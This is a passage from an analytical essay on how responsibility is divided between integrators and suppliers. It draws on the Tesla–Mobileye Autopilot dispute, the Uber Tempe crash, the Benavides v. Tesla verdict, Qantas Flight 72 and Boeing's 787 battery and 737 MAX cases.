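Mobileye then published a more specific account, saying it had raised concerns about hands-free driving from May 2015. Fortune (2016) reported Mobileye's claim that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had promised Shashua in person that drivers would have to keep their hands on the wheel. In the statement carried by Just Auto, Mobileye said Tesla nevertheless launched Autopilot with a hands-free mode in late 2015. Tesla called Mobileye's account inaccurate. Electrek (2016) noted that Mobileye had not tried to refute some of Tesla's most serious allegations.

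Both companies could be partly right, since Mobileye may have had a safety concern and a commercial grievance. Drivers could take their hands off the wheel for minutes at a time, whatever Musk had promised.

### How the NTSB divided the causes

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to give way, together with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It listed Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because it let the driver disengage for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla warned against. The board did not assign percentages to these factors. It calculated that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see and respond to each other. The Florida Highway Patrol cited the truck driver for a noncriminal traffic violation.

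The board asked Tesla and five other carmakers to restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for, and to find a better way to check drivers' attention than sensing force on the steering wheel. It made no recommendations to component suppliers.

Tesla had already changed the software in September 2016. Above 45 mph, the first warning now came after two minutes, or three if the car was following another vehicle. A driver who drew three warnings lost automatic steering for an hour or until restarting the car. Drivers could still use Autopilot on any road with adequate lane markings. In March 2019, another Tesla using partial automation drove under a truck's trailer in Delray Beach, Florida, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*. Tesla had by then replaced Mobileye's vision system with its own, so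 changing the supplier had not removed the danger.

### Should a stated limit free the supplier?

Mobileye relied on a technical limit, that its braking system did not cover crossing vehicles, and on the assumption that drivers would keep their hands on the wheel.

Mobileye has a good defence on the technical limit, because its competitors' products had the same limit and Tesla wrote the additional braking logic itself. The assumption about drivers' hands is harder to judge, because Tesla alone decided how long a driver could let go of the wheel. If a clear warning to the company in control did not reduce a supplier's responsibility, suppliers would have less reason to give one. Mobileye, which had 27 carmakers as customers, would also have found it difficult to vet everything they built.

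But Mobileye's own account weakens its defence, because a supplier that learns its customer is ignoring a safety limit has a weaker defence than one that has only written the limit down. If Musk promised hands-on driving and Tesla then launched a hands-free mode, Mobileye knew from late 2015 that Tesla was not meeting its condition. It says that it made "substantial efforts" after the launch, but it did not announce the break with Tesla until July 2016, two months after the death at Williston.

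Tesla sold drivers software that let them exceed the limits stated in its manual. The NTSB did not think the manual was enough. Board member Christopher Hart, joined by the chairman, wrote that very few owners read the manual and that the system should work only where its designers meant it to. This argument applies less strongly to Mobileye, because a carmaker's engineers can fairly be expected to act on a supplier's warning. Mobileye also depended on Tesla to enforce its limits, whereas Tesla could enforce its own in its software.

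Under a reasonable rule, a supplier would not be responsible if it had warned of a specific limit and the company it warned could enforce it. This protection would end once the supplier learned that the company was ignoring the limit. The supplier should then have to use whatever power it has, for example by refusing further deliveries until the customer fixes the problem. The supply contract would need to permit this, or the supplier could be in breach. By its own account, Mobileye gave the warning in time but was slow to act on what followed. Neither federal agency decided whether Mobileye should have done more.

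### The last 5.6 seconds in Tempe

In the Tempe crash, the carmaker, Volvo, was the supplier. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had installed its own experimental driving system in Volvo XC90s, so Uber was both integrator and deployer. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of these cars struck a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crossing. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the sequence of events from the car's data.

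| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian about 350 feet ahead and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, classifies her as an unknown object; the system predicts that she will stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that she will travel along the next lane |
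| 1.5 | She is an unknown object again, now partly in the car's lane; the system plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | She is a bicycle directly in the car's path; steering around her is no longer possible, and a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | The delay ends; the system sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the steering wheel |
| 0 | The car hits her at 39 mph |

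Uber's system detected the pedestrian early but never correctly predicted her path. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object. It also was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried about false alarms. When avoiding a collision required hard braking, the system waited while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, even though harder braking could have made the impact less severe.

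Removing the delay alone would have helped only a little. Uber capped braking at 7 metres per second squared and let it increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. Starting from no braking, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds (7 ÷ 5) to reach the cap, but only 1.2 seconds remained when the system detected the emergency.

### Why the Volvo's own brakes were off

The XC90 came with Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo had made it possible for Uber to set the car up this way, and the companies gave two reasons for not running both systems at once. The systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each could misread the other's signals. Volvo also had not designed the brake module to decide which command to follow if both systems tried to brake.

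The problem arose at the interface between Volvo's and Uber's systems. Volvo's braking system worked in an ordinary XC90, where no other automated system controlled the brakes. Uber added a second automated system, and switching Volvo's off resolved the conflict between them but removed a protection that Uber did not fully replace.

Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. With no action from the driver, its system would have started braking 1.4 seconds before the original impact. In 17 cases, the car would have slowed enough for her to get clear, and in the other three it would have hit her at below 10 mph. Volvo had an interest in this result, and the simulation assumed ideal sensors. The car was also travelling at about 43 mph, the top speed at which the system could detect and brake for pedestrians. However, Thatcham Research, a British research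 organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

The two systems turned out to be compatible in principle. Before testing resumed in December 2018, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command takes priority. Uber also removed the delay, kept an object's history when its classification changed, and put two people in each car again. It limited the tests to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. The main changes to the interface required only technology that was already available in March, though the work took time and Volvo's cooperation.

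### What the board found about the operator, Uber and Arizona

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Records from a video service showed that her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards where she had put her phone for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and looked up about one second before the impact. The board estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and react in time to prevent the crash.

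The board found that Uber's poor safety culture contributed to the crash. The company had no dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew in each car from two operators to one, partly because a new tablet made it easier to record unusual events. The change let Uber run more cars. Cameras in the cars filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the footage. Uber's main protection in an emergency was the operator monitoring the automation. The board cited extensive research showing that people are bad at this task, especially when the automation seldom fails.

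The NTSB also listed two contributing factors: the pedestrian's decision to cross there, probably affected by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight. It did not list Volvo among the causes. Arizona did not require a safety application from companies that tested with a person in the car. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the state's oversight committee met only twice and that state bodies collected no safety information from the companies. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to submit a plan for managing crash risks and inattentive operators, and have experts review the plan before granting a permit.

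### Who answered, and the moral crumple zone

Uber settled with members of the pedestrian's family within two weeks, for an undisclosed sum. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's right to test in the state. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

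This outcome resembles what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone." In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human can get the blame, even if that person had only limited control over what the system did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

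The criminal cases fit this description well. Uber chose to build in the delay, use a single operator and disable Volvo's braking, but only the operator was convicted of a crime. Expecting her to be the last safeguard was also partly unrealistic, since the system alerted her 0.2 seconds before the impact, when she could do almost nothing.

Yet Elish's idea concerns people who get blamed for things they could barely control, and the operator could have controlled this car. She could brake or steer at any moment, the road was lit, and Uber prohibited phone use. The evidence supports the conclusion that she helped cause the death. Uber was also blamed. It settled with the family, and the NTSB devoted much of its report to the company's failings.

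The facts therefore support a narrower version of the claim, that the operator deserved some blame but bore all of the criminal punishment for a failure that Uber had made more likely and could have foreseen. Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, so it knew the rule alone was not keeping operators' eyes on the road.

### Dividing the damages in Benavides v. Tesla

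In August 2025, a Miami jury had to quantify a similar division of responsibility between a driver and a carmaker. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Florida when he bent down to pick up a phone. The car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

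The jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible and McGee 67 per cent. McGee had settled separately and was not a defendant at the trial. Tesla was liable for about $43 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026).

The $43 million is already Tesla's share. The jury's whole compensatory figure was therefore about $130 million (43 ÷ 0.33), and McGee's share about $87 million. Florida uses several liability, so Tesla owes only its own part. The choice of rule would matter a great deal if the driver could pay nothing:

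| Rule for compensatory damages | Tesla pays | Victims go without |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability (Florida's rule) | $43m | $87m |
| Joint and several liability | $130m | $0 |

Several liability did little to limit Tesla's total bill, however, because the jury imposed the punitive damages on Tesla alone. These damages were more than four times Tesla's share of the compensation and brought Tesla's total to about $243 million.

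Tesla has appealed. On 9 July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief asking the federal appeals court to throw out the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. They argue that the trial court ignored a limit in Florida law and that very large punitive awards discourage useful innovation.

The effect of that limit depends on which compensatory figure the court multiplies. Tripling Tesla's $43 million share would cap punitive damages at $129 million, cutting the award by $71 million, while tripling the full $130 million would set the cap at $390 million and leave the award unchanged. A Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems stalled in committee in March 2026, though its sponsor can introduce it again. When the states filed their brief in July, the appeals court had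 not ruled and the $243 million verdict still stood.

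## Qantas Flight 72 and its two suppliers' computers

A regulator must approve an airliner's design before the aircraft can carry passengers, whereas no regulator had to approve Uber's combination of its own driving system with Volvo's car. The aviation regulator issues a type certificate once the manufacturer has shown that a new design meets the airworthiness rules. The certificate holder then answers to the regulator for the whole aircraft, including components bought from other companies.

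A company assigned in advance to look for dangerous interactions can still miss one. On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth as Qantas Flight 72 twice pitched nose-down over the Indian Ocean. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) traced both pitch-downs to a Northrop Grumman unit that sent false data and Airbus software that failed to filter all of it out.

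### How Airbus and its supplier divided the work

Airbus applied in 1988 to certify the A330 and the A340, which share most of their systems. The European rule on aircraft systems required Airbus to show that the systems were safe "considered separately and in relation to other systems". The worse the effect of a failure, the rarer the failure had to be. For a "catastrophic" failure, one that could destroy the aircraft, the limit was once in a billion flight hours. For a "hazardous" one, which might seriously injure or kill a few of the people on board, the limit was once in 10 million flight hours.

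Manufacturers break such requirements down from the aircraft to its systems, and then to each system's equipment and software. They then test in the opposite direction, from single parts up to the complete aircraft. Verification checks that a product meets its requirements, while validation checks that the requirements themselves are right.

In February 1990 Airbus issued its specification for the air data units, which measure values such as airspeed and altitude. It covered their functions, data formats, reliability and self-tests, limited how often a unit could send wrong data, and required the supplier to analyse how a unit could fail. Because integration was Airbus's job, the specification did not state how other systems would use the data, including what the flight computers would do with wrong data.

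Two industry documents now guide this kind of work. ARP4754, which the engineering society SAE published in 1996, covers aircraft systems. Engineers who follow it trace each requirement to its origin, state their assumptions, pass them on and support them with data. DO-178, from the American standards body RTCA, covers software. Its 1992 edition, DO-178B, introduced five levels of rigour, with level A for software that could contribute to a catastrophic failure. DO-178C followed in 2011. Manufacturers use both documents to show regulators that they comply, although neither is a regulation.

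Airbus designed the A330's flight controls before ARP4754 existed and under DO-178A, an older edition of the software guidance. Both the flight computers and the air data units had to meet that edition's strictest level.

### How a second spike got past the filter

The A330 carries three air data units, each with its own sensor for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift, so the flight computers lower the nose automatically. The computers can compare the three readings and identify one that disagrees with the other two. The 737 MAX software involved in the crashes of 2018 and 2019 relied on one sensor at a time.

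For most measurements the flight computers used the middle of the three values. That could go wrong for angle of attack, because sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage and sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. When the aircraft slips sideways, the two on the right can both be wrong in the same way and outvote the correct one. Airbus therefore had the computers average units 1 and 2, and use all three only as a check. The filter worked like this:

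1. The computer compares each reading with the middle of the three, 25 times a second.
2. If unit 1 or unit 2 strays too far from the middle value, the computer holds the last good angle for 1.2 seconds and ignores new readings.
3. If a unit's reading stays wrong for more than one second, the computer rejects that unit's air data for the rest of the flight.
4. When the 1.2 seconds end, the computer averages the current readings from units 1 and 2. For this one sample it does not check them against the middle value or apply its usual limit on how fast the angle can change.

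A false reading that lasts less than a second does not get the unit rejected. If the same unit is sending another false reading at the moment the holding period ends, the computer uses it as if it were good. Airbus reconstructed the first pitch-down in a simulation:

| Time since the first spike began | Reading from unit 1 | Angle the flight computer used |
|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° |
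| 0 seconds | False high reading | 2.3° (held) |
| Less than 1 second | 2.3° again | 2.3° (held) |
| 1.2 seconds | 50.6°, from a second spike | 26° |
| About 1.6 seconds | 2.3° again | Falling gradually from 26° |

Unit 2 still gave the correct 2.3°, so the average was (50.6 + 2.3) ÷ 2, or about 26°. The limit on how fast the angle could change normally slows a false rise, but here it applied only after the rise, so it delayed the return to the correct value.

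At 26° two automatic protections acted together. The stall protection moved the elevators (the control surfaces on the tail) by 4°, and the protection against a tendency to pitch up at high speed added 6°. The total of 10° nose-down was close to the most they could command. Above 30° the computers would have switched off the stall protection, so a bigger spike would have done less harm. For about 1.8 seconds the captain's pull on the sidestick had no effect.

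The nose dropped to 8.4° below level, and the aircraft lost 690 feet in 23 seconds. More than 60 passengers had been sitting with their seat belts unfastened, and almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew suffered injuries, 12 of them serious.

The second pitch-down came less than three minutes later, with a command of about 6°. Each flight computer has two channels that make the same calculation and compare the results. Separate teams wrote the software for the two channels, which guards against coding errors, but both teams worked from the same specification, so both channels had the same gap. Because the channels read the data at slightly different moments, their results differed during the first pitch-down, and the system transferred control of the elevators to another computer. That computer used the same filter,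 which let the second set of spikes through. The crew diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia and landed 50 minutes after the first pitch-down.

### How a correction created the gap

Airbus added the holding period when it redesigned the filter to fix an earlier problem. It had started with the filter from its smaller A320, which had no such period. During a test flight in December 1991, sensors 2 and 3 on an A340 were briefly wrong at the same time, and the computers rejected unit 1, which was right. Airbus chose a holding period of 1.2 seconds because that was the longest the aircraft could safely manoeuvre on a remembered angle, so the computers had to take a fresh reading when the time was up.

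Airbus considered the danger of a nose-down command that the crew could not counteract, and classed it as hazardous in a safety assessment of more than 2,000 pages. But it identified only one way for false data to cause such a command, which was for two units to be wrong at once, and calculated that this would happen less than once in a billion flight hours. Airbus believed that the filter could handle any fault in a single unit. It knew that spikes occurred on many flights, but had seen only a few on any one flight.

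The bureau counted one event of this kind in more than 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s, and found that this satisfied the certification guidance for a hazardous failure. But a single event is weak evidence for a rate. Airbus had also set a stricter target of one event in a billion hours. If it had met that target, the chance of seeing any such event in 28 million hours would have been about 3 per cent.

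The regulator was unlikely to catch the mistake. Europe's aviation safety agency told the bureau that a certifying authority would not generally look closely at a change like the one in 1991 unless it arose from a known or high-profile problem. Both Airbus and the agency thought it unlikely that anyone had discussed the change with the regulator at the time. So in practice, approval of the whole aircraft depended heavily on how well Airbus checked its own integration.

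### What nobody could establish about the unit

An air data unit sends each measurement as a value with a label attached. In many of the false readings, the unit's processor had probably attached the label of one measurement to the value of another. The unit checked that values were in range before labelling them, so those checks could not catch this kind of error. Most of the spikes would have passed a later range check too, because they were within the permitted range.

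The unit marked its data on the aircraft's position and motion as invalid but sent the false air data as valid. The crew could have prevented the first pitch-down only by switching off the air data part of the unit. They got no instruction to do so in time, and the bureau concluded that it was not reasonable to expect this of them.

Investigators never found exactly how the fault occurred or what triggered it. They judged a software bug, corrupted software, a hardware fault, heat or vibration, and electromagnetic interference, including from a naval radio station near Learmonth, to be unlikely causes. They could not confirm or rule out that a high-energy particle from the atmosphere had struck a chip, and testing the affected units at a suitable facility was not practical.

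The bureau thought the unit probably had a marginal weakness in its hardware, because it had failed in the same way before. In September 2006 it sent false data for about 30 minutes on another flight of the same aircraft, with no reported effect on the flight path. Maintenance staff tested it, found nothing wrong and returned the aircraft to service. A different unit failed in a similar way on another Qantas A330 in December 2008. These two failures and the one on Flight 72 are the only known cases in more than 128 million hours of operation. An injured passenger could prove that the unit sent false data, but would struggle to show what was wrong inside it.

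### A faulty part in a system meant to tolerate faulty parts

The accident was an emergent failure in the loose sense, because the unit's fault alone would not have caused it. The 2006 flight is good evidence for this, and so is the fact that the filter stopped almost all of the spikes on Flight 72. Airbus also used this model of unit on some A320s, whose older filter would not have let the spikes cause a pitch-down. The gap in the A330's filter had been there since 1992 and was also harmless on its own.

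The failure was arguably strict, because both products seem to have been within specification, as the skin-cancer detector was when it made its expected errors. Airbus's specification allowed a unit to send wrong data without detecting it at most about once in every 33,000 flight hours. Qantas's A330 fleet, in which all three known cases occurred, had one for roughly every 104,000 flight hours. The bureau concluded that the unit appeared to meet the requirement. The flight computers also did what their specification required.

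Although the specification permitted a certain rate of failure, the unit still failed by the specification's own definition, because it no longer performed the functions it was designed for. The permitted rate shows that Airbus expected some false data to arrive marked as valid and had accepted the job of keeping the aircraft safe when that happened.

Airbus bears the larger share of responsibility because it alone wrote the filter, knew about the 1.2 seconds and could test the two products together. The bureau thought engineers could probably have found the gap by systematically checking every type of input in each of the filter's modes, especially at the change from one mode to another. This would be a huge task for a complete flight control system, but more manageable for a small change to a safety-critical function. The later repair also supports giving Airbus the larger share, since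 the company could remove the danger of a pitch-down without anyone knowing why the unit had failed.

The supplier still had a part in the accident. Its unit was supposed to be the main defence against its own bad data. Airbus had also asked the supplier to estimate the rates of ten kinds of wrong output, including an "indeterminate output" that could take any value. Frequent spikes would fit that description, but the supplier did not discuss them in its analysis. The bureau thought Airbus would probably have looked harder at patterns of spikes if the supplier had done so. But Airbus had not specified in its request whether it meant permanent, passing or intermittent errors.

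The bureau found no evidence that Airbus had formally stated its assumption that the filter could withstand any fault in one unit. ARP4754 would later ask engineers to record assumptions of this kind, but the bureau doubted that doing so would have led to more testing, because Airbus thought it had already considered the relevant faults. A narrower statement, that a unit would send only a few spikes per flight, would have given the supplier a specific claim to confirm or deny.

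### How the bureau worded its findings

The bureau listed seven contributing factors. Two concerned Airbus: the "limitation" in the filter, and a development process that "did not fully consider" frequent spikes. Four concerned the supplier: the false data, the probable hardware weakness, self-tests that did not detect the problem, and an analysis that had not identified it. The seventh was the number of passengers not wearing seat belts.

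Only the filter's limitation was rated "significant". The other factors were rated "minor" or not rated. These ratings describe the risk to future flights, so they do not measure shares of responsibility. A factor counts as contributing if, without it, the accident would probably not have happened or would have been less serious, or another contributing factor would probably have been absent. Several factors can meet this test, so the list of factors gives no basis for a percentage split.

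The bureau described a "design limitation", a milder term than the "defect" a claimant's lawyer would choose, and stated that its findings did not apportion blame or liability. It also found that Airbus's safety assessment was consistent with industry standards in the early 1990s. That finding would help Airbus defend against a negligence claim, but would help much less under strict liability for defective products.

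### What the two companies changed

Eight days after the accident, Airbus sent airlines a new procedure for switching off a unit that showed these symptoms. European and Australian regulators made it compulsory in November 2008. When the second Qantas aircraft had the same problem that December, its crew shut off the false air data within 28 seconds, and nobody was hurt. The procedure did not shut down the rest of the unit, so Airbus revised it in January 2009.

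Airbus then rewrote the filter. The new version has no 1.2-second holding period and rejects any unit whose readings oscillate. All of Qantas's A330s had an interim version by November 2009, and by late 2011 the European regulator had certified new software for all but one of the A330 and A340 models. Airbus also checked how the flight computers handled other measurements. It found smaller weaknesses, which mattered only if one of the three units was already out of action, and corrected several filters. It added the lesson about patterns of false data to its guidance for designers.

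Northrop Grumman had a harder task because it did not know what had gone wrong. It first tried having the unit compare the labels and values it sent with the correct ones, but this slowed the processor's other work. At Airbus's request, it then made an existing test of the output connections more sensitive. Under the new settings, a unit stops sending air data when two of its output lines fail the test. Previously, every line had to fail before the unit reported a serious fault. The test uses dummy data, so it may not catch every case of mislabelled measurements.

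### What is known about the passengers' claims

Lawyers for injured passengers and crew filed a class action in the United States against both Airbus and Northrop Grumman, according to Australian Aviation's *Qantas A330 plunge passengers sue Airbus* (2010). The victims therefore did not have to choose between Northrop Grumman, which made the faulty unit, and Airbus, which was responsible for the whole aircraft.

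In December 2011, about the time of the bureau's final report, 144 passengers settled out of court for up to A$400,000 each. The NZ Herald also reported that 16 people with more severe injuries were starting a separate class action in the United States against the same two companies, and AVweb's *Airline, Manufacturers Still Paying For 2008 Incident* described them as preparing to sue.

Accounts differ on who paid the 144 passengers. An International Business Times headline, *Qantas Compensates 144 Passengers of Perth-Bound Flight with $400,000 each*, names the airline. A thread on the pilots' forum PPRuNe, *QANTAS Airbus A330-303, VH-QPA 7 October 2008*, links to a news story and attributes the money to Airbus and Northrop Grumman. Both could be partly true if the airline paid first and then recovered money from the manufacturers, but neither account mentions this.

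Crew members, including the captain, reached a settlement in 2018, according to a news story that the blog Mad About Planes (2018) reposted. The settlement's terms are confidential, and both Airbus and Northrop Grumman declined to comment on them. None of these accounts gives either company's share of the money.

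## Boeing's suppliers, the 787 battery and the 737 MAX

Airbus itself designed the faulty filter on Flight 72. For the 787, Boeing hired other companies to design whole subsystems as well as build them. As holder of the type certificate, Boeing still answered to the regulator for the complete aircraft.

On 7 January 2013, cleaners found smoke in a Japan Airlines 787 at a gate in Boston, after the passengers and crew had left. A lithium-ion battery had caught fire in the aircraft, which Boeing had delivered 18 days earlier. One firefighter suffered minor injuries. On 16 January a battery of the same model failed during an All Nippon Airways flight in Japan, and the crew made an emergency landing. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded US 787s that day, and other countries grounded theirs.

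### Who designed and tested the battery

Each 787 had two of these batteries. The main battery powered selected electronics, and the other started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail. Each battery had eight cells filled with a flammable liquid. A short circuit inside a cell can heat it until its chemical reactions sustain themselves, which engineers call thermal runaway. The cell then vents smoke and hot gas.

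The NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014) traces the contracts for the 787 battery. In May 2004 Boeing hired the French company Thales to design the subsystem that included the batteries. With Boeing's agreement, Thales subcontracted the battery to GS Yuasa of Kyoto and the charging system to Securaplane. GS Yuasa then hired Kanto Aircraft Instrument, three tiers below Boeing, to design the circuit boards that monitored the battery.

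| Company | Work | Testing and checking |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing (integrator) | Wrote the battery's specification, with Thales taking part | Assess the safety of the electrical system; approve the suppliers' tests; oversee Thales |
| Thales (tier 1) | Designed the subsystem | Pass on the specification; audit its suppliers; deliver the required tests and analyses to Boeing |
| GS Yuasa (tier 2) | Designed and built the battery | Test the battery; analyse how it could fail; inspect the finished cells |
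| Securaplane (tier 2) | Designed and built the charging system | Provide the tests and analyses that the specification required for it |

Another company, UTC Aerospace Systems, ran a laboratory where engineers tested the parts together as one electrical system.

### One documented test and 14,000 industrial cells

In its safety assessment, Boeing classed battery venting with fire as catastrophic and venting without fire as hazardous. The limits were therefore once in a billion flight hours and once in 10 million, the same as for the A330. Boeing decided that only overcharging could start a fire, and it required strong protection against overcharging. It assumed that a short circuit inside a cell would make only that cell vent, and that the aircraft's ventilation would deal with the smoke.

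The main evidence that runaway would not spread was a test by GS Yuasa in November 2006. Engineers drove a steel nail through one cell, which vented, while its neighbours grew hotter but did not vent. The companies told the NTSB about other nail tests but had no records of them. GS Yuasa ran the documented test on an early version of the battery, at an ordinary temperature and without grounding it (in service, the battery's case is electrically connected to the aircraft's structure). After the two failures, the testing company UL and Japan's transport safety board repeated the test under various conditions.

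| Nail test | Temperature | Grounded? | Did runaway spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | About 10–15°C | No | No |
| UL | 11–14°C | Yes, by one wire | No |
| UL | 70°C | No | Yes, to all the cells |
| Japanese board | 30°C | No | No |
| Japanese board | 30°C | Yes | Yes |
| Japanese board | 70°C | Yes | Yes |

The battery's maximum operating temperature was 70°C, and thermal runaway spread in both tests at that temperature. Six tests, each run once, are too few to estimate a probability, but they show that the result depended on conditions the 2006 test left out.

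Boeing also needed to know how often a cell would vent. GS Yuasa had about 14,000 similar cells in industrial use, and none had failed. From this the companies estimated one venting in 10 million flight hours. When the second battery failed, the world's 787s had flown fewer than 52,000 hours, so at that rate the expected number of failures was:

52,000 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.0052

Two failures in 52,000 hours is one every 26,000 hours, about 385 times the predicted rate. If the prediction had been right and the failures independent, the chance of two or more in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000.

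The main weakness of the evidence from industrial cells was that they did a different job from the aircraft cells. Aircraft cells, for example, go through repeated changes of altitude. The NTSB accepted the statistical method but found no documented comparison of how the two kinds of cell would be used. The sample itself may have been large enough. If all 14,000 industrial cells had run continuously for two years, they would have matched about 31 million hours of operation by eight-cell batteries. With no failures in that time, the failure rate would be below about one in 10 million hours, with 95 per cent confidence.

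### How the assumption passed every reviewer

The assumption that runaway would stay in one cell went through several reviews:

1. GS Yuasa's analysis of possible failures gave a failure rate for the cells but did not discuss the dangerous effects of a failure, such as overheating.
2. Boeing, Thales and GS Yuasa all concluded from the nail test that runaway would not spread. Boeing's safety assessment relied on this conclusion without stating it as an assumption or justifying it.
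3. Boeing's specification did not say how the battery should behave with one cell in runaway. GS Yuasa had put space and insulation between the cells, but nobody had to prove that these were sufficient.
4. Boeing employees whom the FAA had authorised to act for it reviewed the assessment and missed the gap.
5. The FAA's own engineers missed it too. One of the FAA's special conditions for this battery required a design that ruled out self-sustaining rises in temperature, but no document linked that condition to a test.

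ARP4754 asked engineers to state and support their assumptions, and suggested limiting the damage if an important one proved wrong. Boeing said it had followed similar draft guidance from the FAA, but the NTSB found that Boeing's analysis did not appear to do so.

The companies also had two warnings. In November 2006 a development battery caught fire at Securaplane, and in July 2009 a cell vented at the UTC laboratory. Investigators suspected an internal short circuit both times. GS Yuasa and Thales responded by adding protection against improper charging, with Boeing's approval. This was sensible given the faults they had identified, but it did not protect against short circuits with other causes.

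### What the auditors did not look for

After the Boston fire, NTSB investigators visited GS Yuasa's factory. Workers there wound strips of foil into rolls and pressed them flat, which could wrinkle the foil. Welding released metal particles near open cells. Wrinkles and particles can each cause an internal short circuit, and the scanner that inspected finished cells could miss both wrinkles and small particles.

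Thales had audited GS Yuasa twice and found 11 discrepancies, none directly related to making the cells. Thales did not realise that the process could create such defects. Boeing relied on Thales to audit GS Yuasa and had not done so itself. Boeing had an inspector at the factory, but the contracts allowed the inspector to check only agreed items. The inspector had to report any problem to a Boeing representative in the United States, who would raise it through Thales. The FAA had not audited the factory either. It regarded the battery as a redundant system, so its software for choosing suppliers to inspect did not select GS Yuasa.

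The evidence against the factory is incomplete. France's accident investigation agency, which Thales advised, objected that nobody had found stray metal in the burnt battery or proved that the wrinkles caused harmful deposits of lithium. The NTSB could not determine what had started the short circuit.

The board named the short circuit as the probable cause. It said the incident happened because Boeing had not required a design that would limit the worst effects of a short circuit, and the FAA had not noticed the omission. The statement of cause does not mention Thales or GS Yuasa, although the board criticised GS Yuasa's manufacturing in a separate finding. The board addressed 15 new recommendations to the FAA, two to Boeing, one to GS Yuasa and none to Thales.

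This was an emergent failure in the loose sense. Cells failed far more often than the specification allowed, but a failure started a fire only because the rest of the battery could not contain it. Boeing's redesign added insulation between the cells and put each battery in a steel enclosure that vents outside the aircraft. The FAA approved the changes in April 2013. Like Airbus after Flight 72, Boeing could limit the danger without knowing what had caused the original fault.

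### What Boeing specified for the 737 MAX

Outsourcing explains less about the two 737 MAX accidents, because Boeing itself designed the system central to both. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed 189 and 157 people respectively, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

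The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled at a high angle of attack. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. According to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report on Flight 610, MCAS was added to help the MAX meet a certification rule on pitch control and to make it feel enough like earlier 737s that their pilots would not need simulator training.

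MCAS relied on one angle-of-attack sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. Boeing first limited each activation to 0.6° of stabiliser movement, but raised the limit to 2.5° after flight tests showed that MCAS needed more movement at low speeds. If a pilot used the electric trim switches to bring the nose back up, MCAS reset and could act again five seconds later. The stabiliser could move only 4.2° in the nose-down direction, so two uncorrected activations were enough to move it to the end of its travel.

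Boeing classed a false activation in normal flight as "major", one step below "hazardous". It tested a 0.6° movement in the simulator but not a 2.5° movement, and it did not reproduce the other alarms that a false sensor reading would set off. Its engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activations and judged them no worse than a single one, because they expected crews to correct each time. Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly within three seconds.

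The classification mattered because a "major" failure was allowed once in 100,000 flight hours, but a "hazardous" one only once in 10 million, a limit that generally takes two sensors to meet. KNKT estimated that the MAX fleet had had one sensor failure in about a million hours of sensor operation. At roughly that rate, a single sensor would meet the "major" limit but fail about ten times too often to meet the "hazardous" one.

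Rockwell Collins, now part of Collins Aerospace, supplied the MCAS software to Boeing's specification. KNKT criticises what Boeing designed MCAS to do, and lists no error in the MCAS code among the contributing factors.
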